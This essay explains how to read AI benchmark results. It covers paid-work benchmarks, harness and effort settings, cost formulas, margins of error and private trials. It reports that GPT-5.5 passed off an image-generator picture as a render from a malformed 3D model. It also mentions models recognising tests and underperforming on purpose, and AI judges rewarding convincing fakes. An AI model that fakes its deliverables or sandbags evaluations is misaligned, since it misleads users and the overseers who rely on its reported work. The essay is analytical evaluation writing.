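The kind of work probably matters most. GDPval consists mainly of research and writing, delivered as documents and spreadsheets. RLI contains only projects whose results judges could see or hear, which favours video, design and 3D modelling, where models are generally weaker.

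Brand and Burnham also point to the length of RLI projects. But later results in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* show that models do not succeed less often on RLI projects that take people longer. Models fail at some jobs that a skilled person can do quickly, such as transcribing music, and finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours. Length is therefore a poor guide to difficulty within RLI, though it could still help explain differences in difficulty between benchmarks.

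The harness may have lowered some scores too. RLI's first evaluations gave agents an hour per project and little of the software they needed. Later evaluations gave them more time and software, but Claude Opus 4.5 still reached only about 4%.

Scores on APEX-Agents depend heavily on its success rule, which requires an agent to satisfy every item on a checklist that averages about four items. If an agent met each of four items 74% of the time, independently, it would pass 30% of the tasks (0.74⁴), because the probabilities multiply as they do for a chain of steps. The match between this figure and the published scores is a coincidence. Mercor also revised the tasks to make them harder for models, so a low score partly reflects its choice of tasks.

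GDPval's 74% combines 60% wins and 14% ties. If two equally good professionals did every task and the judges declared 14% ties, each would win or tie 57% of the time, so parity with a professional is closer to 57% than to 100%. None of these percentages measures the share of paid work that AI can do.

### What has happened since

The best RLI score has risen to 15.8%, achieved by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives an earlier figure of 16.1%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%, a difference of only about five projects.

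Part of the rise comes from a better harness. Agents now get up to 24 hours per project and a desktop with more than 30 professional applications. A second agent criticises the work until it approves the result or the budget runs out. The budget is $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, up from $30 at the benchmark's launch.

Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents* now ranks models on APEX-Agents by mean score, the average share of checklist items they satisfy, instead of the share of tasks they complete. By November 2026, Mercor's *Frontier data for frontier AI* listed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 84.2%, without naming the metric. The rise from 30% to 84.2% may therefore reflect both better models and more lenient scoring. Mercor's *Benchmarking methodology* also describes runs on 240 tasks rather than the original 480.

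On another test of professional work, Gemini 4 Carbon has a partial-credit score of 77.4% but a pass rate of 45.9%, according to Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*. This gap is similar to the one on OSWorld 2.0.

OpenAI has moved to GDPval v2, an internal successor to GDPval with longer projects. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on GDPval v2.

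Artificial Analysis runs its own adaptation of the original, in which an AI judge compares models with one another. GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 Elo points below the older GPT-5.6 Sol, so under the standard Elo formula the judge would prefer GPT-6 Astra's work in about 44% of pairings between the two. GPT-6 Astra did better than the older model on two other tests of office work. Two benchmarks built from paid tasks can rank the same models differently.

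### Tasks and jobs

Brand and Burnham expect progress on all three benchmarks to correlate with real utility, but they think the tasks are too self-contained for high scores to show that AI can do whole jobs. In their view, even AI with perfect scores would change how people work more than it would replace them. People would spend less time carrying out tasks and more time planning, delegating and checking.

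Suppose a consultant spends 20 hours a week on self-contained tasks and 20 on everything else. If an agent does all the self-contained tasks and the consultant spends 4 hours instructing it and checking its work, the consultant's week shrinks from 40 hours to 24. That is a large gain, but the job still needs a consultant. The expected correlation is a judgement based on what the tasks contain, and the review doesn't compare scores with actual users' gains.

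Each benchmark gives the agent one fixed prompt and grades one set of results, but real clients often don't know exactly what they want until they see a draft. An agent would gain nothing by asking a good question before starting, because nobody would reply. RLI also excludes projects that require direct contact with a client. A system that guesses well from a complete brief could therefore outscore one that is better at clarifying an unclear one.

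The tasks also come with little context. GDPval and RLI supply the relevant files and almost nothing else, although some GDPval tasks require web research. APEX-Agents adds duplicates and irrelevant papers, but none of the three includes a company's wider policies, habits and strategy. For example, an employee might know that one client rejects any report without a summary page, but nobody would think to write that in the brief.

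Benchmarks built from paid work also leave out responsibility for errors. For one RLI project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but it had made the picture with an image generator instead of rendering it from the 3D model, which was malformed. The benchmark counts this as one failed project out of 240. A client who trusted the picture might order fittings for a room that didn't match it. A freelancer who delivered such a picture could lose the client, but when an AI system delivers it, the user usually has to bear the loss.

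Epoch AI has tried to restore some of the context by testing models on its own work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) used 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short articles, and reports that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, satisfied 65% of the grading criteria on average. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gives the verdict on automation as "not yet". A follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), found that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two at the top of Epoch's capabilities index. Eleven tasks from one research organisation can't represent the economy, but the results show that a model can lead a broad index and still fall short of what a particular employer would accept.

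### Whose work do the benchmarks contain?

Researchers have compared benchmarks with O*NET, the US government's database of what people do in each occupation. *AI Agents for Human Work* finds that agent benchmarks concentrate on programming, while 92.4% of employment is in other fields. In one such comparison, reported in *Toward agent benchmarks that reflect human work*, GDPval had the broadest coverage of any benchmark, with 47.8% of work activities and 58.5% of skills. All the benchmarks together covered 56.5% of activities, less than 9 points more than GDPval alone.

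These figures describe how much work a benchmark covers, not how well it tests that work. A benchmark can include an activity but test it with only one tidy example. If a benchmark leaves out an activity, its score provides no direct evidence of whether models are good or bad at it.

Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) argue in *GDPx* that choosing tasks by share of GDP is a mistake, because they expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few sectors that can profit from the strongest models. Their benchmark has 206 tasks in 11 fields, such as chip design and quantitative trading, and deliberately omits government, real estate and insurance. The best model scored 12%. If they are right about revenue, GDPx may be a better guide for investors, but it would still be of little help to the bookkeeper, whose work is much closer to the tasks in GDPval.

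### If these scores became the main target

Paid tasks don't escape Goodhart's law, but the benchmarks differ in what a developer could exploit and in how much protection costs.

GDPval keeps 1,100 of its tasks private, which limits memorisation, but it is harder to stop developers from exploiting the judges' preferences. Brand and Burnham note that little is known about how the expert judges are encouraged to think like paying customers instead of rewarding superficial qualities. A developer could train a model to produce attractive slides without improving the analysis in them. But training a model to improve its presentation can also help users. For example, OpenAI trained GPT-6.2 Astra to follow the templates that professionals supply, which could save an office worker some reformatting.

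RLI is probably the hardest of the three to game, since 230 of its 240 projects are private and people inspect the files. It is also expensive. At $150 per project, running Fable 5 on all 240 could cost $36,000, before paying experts to judge the results. Three experts judge each project, which adds up to 720 verdicts per model.

The Center for AI Safety tried to reduce this expense with an AI judge, which it tuned on earlier models so that the judge's overall success rate for them roughly matched the human rate of 3.3%. The judge then scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9% and Opus 4.8 at 18.8%, two to three times the human scores of 6.3% and 8.3%. It still ranked the models almost correctly, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Recognising the faked bathroom picture required opening the 3D file and examining the shapes, which current agents do poorly. Developers who trained models to score well with such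 a judge could end up rewarding convincing fakes.

APEX-Agents is cheaper to repeat because a language model does the marking, and its checklists consist of specific facts, which are easier to check than a 3D design. But Mercor released the 480 tasks and their checklists publicly, so they can enter training data. (Its current page describes the dataset as entirely open in one place and says the full task set stays private in another.)

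Mercor also licenses more than 50,000 other tasks built by the same network of experts, and says that the top five AI labs use its services. A developer could therefore train on very similar work without seeing any test questions. That training might make the model better for bankers and lawyers too, but the score would be weaker evidence of how well the model does work that Mercor's experts hadn't covered. Mercor has a commercial interest in developers treating the benchmark as important, which is a reason to want outside replication.

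### Putting time and money in the score

Some benchmarks go further and estimate what the work is worth. *GDPval* includes estimates of speed and cost that allow for a person reviewing the model's work and redoing it when necessary. Comparing only the model's running time with a professional's would greatly exaggerate the saving. A simple version of the calculation is

expected time = review time + (1 − success rate) × time by hand

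Suppose reviewing takes 1 hour and writing instructions takes almost no time. On a 7-hour task with a 74% success rate, the expected time is 1 + 0.26 × 7, or 2.8 hours, a saving of 60%. On a 29-hour project with a 4% success rate, it is 28.8 hours, a saving of about 10 minutes. The formula assumes that the reviewer notices every failure, which favours the model, and that a failed draft is worthless, which counts against it. Since the success rate comes from the benchmark, anything that inflates it also inflates the estimated saving. The calculation takes little extra work once someone has measured how long review takes.

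RLI reports the total price of the projects an agent completes and the average percentage saved by using it. The second measure counts a failed project as a saving of 0%, although the customer has paid for the attempt and has no usable work. If Fable 5 spent its full $150 limit on every project and succeeded on 15.8% of them, each accepted project would cost about $950, by the same reasoning as cost-of-pass, while the average project cost its original client about $600. Actual spending is lower because most runs stay under the limit, but the $950 also leaves out the cost of checking the work.

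Scale Labs' *The Cost of Reliable AI* takes a different approach, fixing the reliability a company wants and looking for the cheapest way to reach it. The agent classifies a case and rates its own confidence, and passes the case to a person if it isn't confident enough:

total cost = model cost + share of cases reviewed × human cost per case

The published totals for CliniCARE-Bench, one of the two benchmarks behind the tool, are based on a human cost of $25 per reviewed case. The other two totals below use the same formula at $1 and $100. The reliability target is 85% for all of them.

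| Model | Model cost | Cases reviewed | Total at $1 | Total at $25 | Total at $100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | $0.92 | 35.2% | $1.28 | $9.72 | $36.12 |
| GPT-5.5 | $1.51 | 33.2% | $1.84 | $9.81 | $34.71 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $2.05 | 36.4% | $2.41 | $11.15 | $38.45 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.21 | 57.2% | $0.78 | $14.51 | $57.41 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $0.95 | 100% | $1.95 | $25.95 | $100.95 |

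When human time is very cheap, Luna is the best choice because it costs little to run, even though it needs a lot of review. Sonnet 5 is best when human time costs $25, and GPT-5.5 is best at $100 because it sends the fewest cases to a person. Gemini 3.1 Pro can reach the target only if a person reviews every case, so the company would do better to pay the person and not use the model. Like the expenditure-adjusted score, this measure ranks models differently for different users, and it gives a model credit if it can identify the cases it is likely to get wrong.

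The total leaves out the cost of the remaining errors. At 85% reliability, 15 cases in 100 are wrong. If each error cost $30, as the bookkeeper's unnoticed errors do, they would add $4.50 per case to every model's total. That wouldn't change the ranking, but it could make a stricter reliability target worth paying for.

If this cost became the headline figure, a developer couldn't lower it just by making a model sound confident, because overconfident errors would make the model miss the reliability target. The developer could still lower it by training on the test cases or tuning the model's confidence to them. A company with different cases might then get less than 85% reliability from the same settings. The measure is cheap to run where correct answers already exist, as they do for classification, but a company would first need experts to label enough of its own cases.

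### Utility as a change in a person

All these measures grade the work. Mondal and Bhardwaj want to grade what happens to the person who uses the system, and define utility as

utility = capability after using the system − capability before

Capability here means several measurements, such as speed, quality of decisions and skill retained, and the result depends on the baseline. Suppose the bookkeeper needs 60 minutes to match a batch by hand. After a year with a model, she needs 40 minutes with it but 70 without it, because she is out of practice. A benchmark doesn't record that the model now saves her 30 minutes compared with working alone, or that she is 10 minutes slower alone than she was a year ago.

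In Mondal and Bhardwaj's four-stage procedure, an evaluator lists the people affected and their goals, chooses measurements for each goal, predicts how the system will change people's abilities, and then follows those people over time. In a hypothetical company, a coding assistant helps senior engineers but harms junior engineers' skills and makes security review worse. Mondal and Bhardwaj would report these three results separately, because an average would hide who is worse off.

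The case for this approach rests partly on 28 examples (25 in one passage) of systems that did well on some measure and then disappointed in use. They include code assistants that introduced security flaws and legal tools that invented citations. Several have little to do with generative AI, such as a hospital model that missed 67% of sepsis cases and the COMPAS system used in criminal sentencing.

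Mondal and Bhardwaj say the cases show that the gap is systematic rather than anecdotal. The cases show that such failures occur in several fields and take different forms. They can't show how often failures occur, because the main text gives no rule for selecting the cases and they include no successes for comparison. To estimate the frequency, researchers would have to choose a sample of deployments before knowing how they turned out.

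The obvious objection is that following many users for months is expensive. Mondal and Bhardwaj reply that failures in use cost far more, and they propose simulated users and cheaper stand-in measurements, both checked against data from real deployments. The cost of failures justifies the expense only if the evaluation would have caught them in time, and the cheaper methods rely on proxies again. Mondal and Bhardwaj acknowledge that simulated users may share the blind spots of the system under test, so they would not judge a system's usefulness from simulation alone.

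It would be good for developers to aim for real improvements in people's abilities, but a published figure for improvement would still be a proxy. A developer could recruit the users who benefit most, or stop measuring before skills decline. Mondal and Bhardwaj would require evaluators to register the groups, measurements and timetable in advance, which makes such selection easier to detect. Results would still take time, and a developer may have already replaced the model by the end of a study that follows users for a year.

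## How should a reader use an aggregate result?

User studies of a model appear months after its release, so most readers have to judge a new model by its announcement. On 17 November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, its new top model, and GPT-6.2 Sol, a cheaper one. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* says that both do better on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens. The same day, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported that Astra scored 5 points higher than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, and ranked second behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. What a reader can infer from those 5 points depends on several details.

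### Which index, and which version?

Astra's new score is 62. That number can be compared only with other values on the same index, and only within one version of it. Artificial Analysis gave the older GPT-6 Astra 61 on one version of its index, 53 on a later one (version 4.3) and 57 on version 5. A reader who takes the old score from the wrong table gets the wrong gain:

| Score used for GPT-6 Astra | Apparent gain of GPT-6.2 Astra |
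|---|---|
| 61 (earlier version) | 1 point |
| 53 (version 4.3) | 9 points |
| 57 (version 5) | 5 points |

Only the scores in the last row are directly comparable. The scores change because Artificial Analysis replaces tests, sometimes with new ones that have nearly the same name. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists Terminal-Bench 2.1 and FrontierCode 1.1 among its retired tests, while the current index uses Terminal-Bench 4.0 and FrontierCode 2.0.

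Rounding can distort small differences between scores. On a separate index for coding agents, Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) gives Gemini 4 Neon 59 and the older Gemini 4 Carbon 55, but describes the lead as 3 points, not 4. Both can be true if, for example, the unrounded scores are 58.5 and 55.4.

So far, a reader can infer that GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 5 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on version 5's tests, using version 5's weighting.

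### Which harness, and how much spending?

GPT-6 Astra's launch in September shows how much the harness can matter. In ARC-AGI-3, a system has to work out unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 99.9%. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published the same day by ARC Prize, which runs the test, reports two scores, 62.7% and 99.9%.

The lower score comes from ARC Prize's Standard harness, which lets a model carry forward whatever notes it chooses to keep. The higher one comes from a "Provider Adapter" harness, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that it can reuse earlier work. The two headline figures also come from different effort settings, which control how much the model reasons. The full results separate the two influences:

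| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

With effort held fixed, the better harness adds 36 points at max and 60 at medium. Higher spending doesn't explain the gain, since that harness was also cheaper at every setting in the table. Higher effort settings also cost less, because the model finished the games in fewer actions. Both headline figures are correct. The Standard result is the one to compare with other developers' models on the same harness, and the other shows what this model can do when the software around it preserves its reasoning. A reader who compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with another model's Standard result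 would be comparing software as well as models.

The GPT-6.2 announcement has a similar problem with effort settings. OpenAI says that Astra beat Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, at about 5% of the cost per task. According to IBTimes UK, OpenAI compared Astra at xhigh effort with Fable at max. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, calls this the most extreme of OpenAI's cost comparisons and suspects that Fable gained little from the max setting. The cost claim therefore holds for that pair of settings, but it doesn't establish how the two models compare when a customer spends the same amount on each.

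Fable's first place on the Artificial Analysis index also depends on the max setting. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* gives it a score of 65, at $26.54 and 44 minutes per task. At xhigh, as thezvi notes, it scores 62 and ties with Astra. Gemini 4 Neon scores 61 at $6.44 and 21 minutes per task, so Fable's four-point lead over Neon at max costs about $20 more and takes 23 minutes longer per task. Extra effort can also come with a lower score, as on GDP.pdf, the test of long professional documents, where Neon scored 33.4% at high effort and 28.0% at xhigh.

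### Who ran the test, and on which tasks?

By thezvi's count, OpenAI's graphs compare models on nine benchmarks, including GDPval v2, OpenAI's own internal test. Developers choose which results to show, and choosing among benchmarks can make a model look better than it is, just as publishing only the best of many variants can. Artificial Analysis' Coding Agent Index, which isn't on thezvi's list, showed no improvement for Astra.

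The two models' scores on Agents' Last Exam also cover different tasks, with Astra's based on all 122 and Fable's on 113. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reports OpenAI's explanation that the leaderboard leaves out nine tasks on which a fallback model replaced Fable.

A reader can check whether the nine missing tasks could account for the lead. To draw level over all 122 tasks, Fable would have to gain 5.5 × 122 = 671 points from those nine, or about 75 points above its own average on each. That is impossible if its average is over 25%, because scores can't exceed 100%. Leading models score far above 25% on this test, so the missing tasks don't explain the lead. They still matter to a customer, who would get the fallback model's work on tasks like these.

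### How large is the margin of error?

When a developer doesn't report a margin of error, readers can estimate a plausible one from similar tests. Noeri's *A New Frontier of Self-Improving AIs* (2026), from a company that sells customised models, reports standard errors for every result. Those for EnterpriseOps-Gym, a test of office operations, are between 2.9 and 3.8 points. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 29.1% on this test at low effort and 35.8% at max. If the two results were independent, the standard error of the 6.7-point difference would be about 5.2 points, so chance alone could plausibly produce it. Running both settings on the same tasks makes the comparison more precise, but the improvement depends on how often both runs succeed on the same tasks.

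An average of many tests is steadier than any one of them. Suppose each of the ten parts of the Artificial Analysis index had an independent standard error of 3 points. With weights *wᵢ*, the index would have a standard error of

3 × √(w₁² + w₂² + … + w₁₀²) ≈ 1.0 point

and the difference between two models would have one of about 1.4. On that assumption Astra's 5-point gain is 3.5 standard errors, too large to put down to luck, while Neon's 1-point lead over Carbon is well within the noise. This margin covers only chance. Contaminated or faulty questions could shift a score by more, and a larger sample of the same questions wouldn't help.

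### Is the gain spread over many tasks?

According to OpenAI, Astra scored 9 points higher than its predecessor on Terminal-Bench-Science. That test makes up 15% of the aggregate score, so it would contribute 1.35 points, or about a quarter of the 5-point gain. The rest must come from other tests. Artificial Analysis describes Astra as strong in science and factual knowledge, which suggests a fairly broad gain.

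It doesn't seem to extend to coding agents. Besides the flat result on the Coding Agent Index, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks Astra first overall on its benchmark of high-value work but calls it bad at software engineering. OpenAI also says that Astra builds better front ends (the parts of a website that visitors see), but votes by Arena's visitors show no sign of this. IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese news site's weekly summary of Arena's rankings, lists GPT-6.2 Astra at 1761 ± 14 for front-end development and GPT-6 Astra at 1764 ± 8. The margin on the difference is about 16 points, so the new model could be slightly better or slightly worse.

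Sol is a clearer example of a total that hides changes in opposite directions. It gained 2 points on the Intelligence Index but lost 3 on the Coding Agent Index. Artificial Analysis traces the loss to a 14-point drop on one test, where Sol left out key facts more often than its predecessor. That drop would explain the whole loss if the test made up about a fifth of the index. A programmer who needs complete answers to questions about code has reason to be wary of the upgrade, but one who never asks such questions can probably ignore the loss.

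The figures therefore suggest that Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at a range of scientific and knowledge tasks, but they provide no good evidence of an improvement for people who use coding agents. They also don't show how much anyone will gain. According to thezvi, early user feedback was mostly negative, with complaints that Astra solves very hard problems but misjudges what the user wanted. Because these users chose to comment, their feedback can't show how common the problem is, but tests with fully specified tasks would largely miss such misjudgments.

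### Putting in one's own tasks

A reader who has results for separate kinds of task can then replace the index's weights with their own. Suppose a user's work has two types of task, and that system A from earlier succeeds on 70% of the first type and 40% of the second, while system B succeeds on 58% and 54%.

| Mix of the user's work | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 80% first type, 20% second | 64.0% | 57.2% |
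| 50% each | 55.0% | 56.0% |
| 20% first type, 80% second | 46.0% | 54.8% |

A leads if the first type makes up more than about 54% of the work, and B leads otherwise. Even when this ranking is correct for a user, it doesn't determine whether either system is worth using. If the user has the bookkeeper's break-even success rate of 80%, neither system is worth using unchecked for any mix, because neither reaches 80% on either type.

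The answer changes again when the bookkeeper's $3 check is included. The break-even rate is then about 62%, and only A's 70% on the first type exceeds it. Delegating those tasks to A and checking them earns 13 × 0.7 − 8, or $1.10 each. The best plan is therefore to give A the first type and do the second by hand. This holds even for the user whose work is 80% second type, although B's average for that mix is almost 9 points higher. Reweighting shows which system would do better if the user delegated everything, but delegating everything may not be the best choice.

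### A private trial

Published success rates are rarely for the user's own tasks, so the most direct evidence is a trial on a sample of them. Suppose the bookkeeper gives a system 100 past batches for which she knows the right answers, and it succeeds on 80. The Wilson interval, a standard margin of error for success rates, gives the range of true rates compatible with this result:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

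Here *p* is the observed rate, *n* is the number of tasks, and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The range is roughly 71% to 87%, which includes her break-even rate, so delegating without checks could lose her about $3.60 per batch or gain her about $2.70. However, the whole range is above 62%, so the trial supports delegating with checks.

How many tasks she needs depends on how far the system is from her threshold. The table gives the approximate number for an 80% chance of showing that a system is better than the break-even rate of 80%:

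| True success rate | Tasks needed |
|---|---|
| 85% | 470 |
| 90% | 110 |
| 95% | 40 |

A small trial can show that a system is clearly good enough or clearly not, but a close case takes hundreds of tasks. A trial that large may cost more than the decision is worth, since a system that barely passes the threshold earns the reader little.

Comparing two systems works best if both do the same tasks. Suppose that of 100 tasks, A alone succeeds on 12, B alone succeeds on 4, and both get the same result on the other 84. Only the 16 tasks where they differ help show which is better. Two equally good systems would split those 16 at least this unevenly about 8% of the time, so A's 8-point lead is only weak evidence that it is better.

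Success rates on smaller groups of tasks are even harder to estimate. If only 20 of the 100 tasks are of the second type and a system succeeds on 8, its true success rate on that type could be anywhere from 22% to 61%. Rare, serious errors are the hardest to detect. Even if none occur in a trial of 100 tasks, the true rate could be as high as about 3%. At $300 per error, that would cost $9 per task, more than the bookkeeper gains from a success.

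The sample of tasks also has to resemble future work. Tasks picked because they are interesting or easy to mark would bring back the faults of a public benchmark. The user should run the trial with the harness and effort setting they intend to pay for, record the time spent writing instructions and checking results, and set some tasks aside to test the next model. If possible, whoever marks the results shouldn't know which system produced them.

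### A buyer, a forecaster and a regulator

A buyer can use an index to choose two or three systems to try, then test them on their own tasks and compare the costs. Different rankings may suit different work. Fable 5.2 leads the Artificial Analysis index but is eighth in Arena's general ranking, 25 points behind Gemini 4 Carbon. Under the Elo formula, voters would prefer Carbon's answer to Fable's about 54% of the time. Someone who wants pleasant answers to everyday questions might give more weight to Arena's votes, while someone with long technical tasks might rely more on the index. A buyer doesn't need to know how either score has changed since last year.

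A forecaster needs the trend in scores, and can tolerate errors that would mislead a buyer. If faulty questions lower every model's score by the same amount, the trend doesn't change. A change of scale distorts it more. GPT-6 Astra's score fell by 8 points between two versions of the index and then rose by 4 on another, so a chart that joined the published scores would show changes unrelated to progress. The forecaster should use one version for all models, including old ones, and keep the harness and effort settings as similar as possible. Moving Fable from xhigh to max effort adds 3 points, more than half of what Astra gained from a new release. A test on which a model has already scored 99.9% can't measure much further progress.

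Cost claims need the same care. *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) presents the model as offering frontier-level intelligence at a lower cost. Artificial Analysis found that Neon costs about 17% less per task than Carbon but uses about 15% more output tokens, so the saving comes entirely from Google's lower prices. Buyers still benefit, but a forecaster would be wrong to read the lower cost as a gain in efficiency.

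A regulator judging dangerous capability has to ask what a determined user could do with a system, and a low score may understate that. A regulator who saw only the Standard result on ARC-AGI-3 would have concluded that GPT-6 Astra failed at more than a third of the test, but with a different harness it scored almost 100%. Evaluators call getting a model to show its full ability "elicitation". Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on another model in the Gemini 4 series, has a section on elicitation. Its assessment of chemical and biological risks also has a section on "evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance", the possibility that a model recognises a test and does worse on purpose.

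Safeguards can also hide capability. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Mythos has looser restrictions, mainly in biology and cybersecurity. A low score for Fable in those fields might reflect its restrictions, which someone could find a way around. thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes Anthropic's account of a trial in which people used Mythos on biological research scenarios. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. But Anthropic attributed the teams' operational problems partly to its products and tools, and not necessarily to the model, so better tools might have led to better results.

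Averages are also a poor guide to misuse. The bookkeeper would reject a system that succeeds 5% of the time, but an attacker who can easily retry and recognise success might accept it, because 50 independent attempts would give a 92% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). And a broad index could stay almost level while a model became much better at one dangerous task. A regulator therefore needs separate results for each danger, obtained with the strongest harness and a large budget.

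High scores can mislead a regulator too. In the laboratory trial, novices with access to models that had done well on biology benchmarks did not clearly do better on the central tasks than novices without it. A high score on a written test is a reason to run such a trial. Regulators can be reassured by a low score only if the testers tried hard to raise it.
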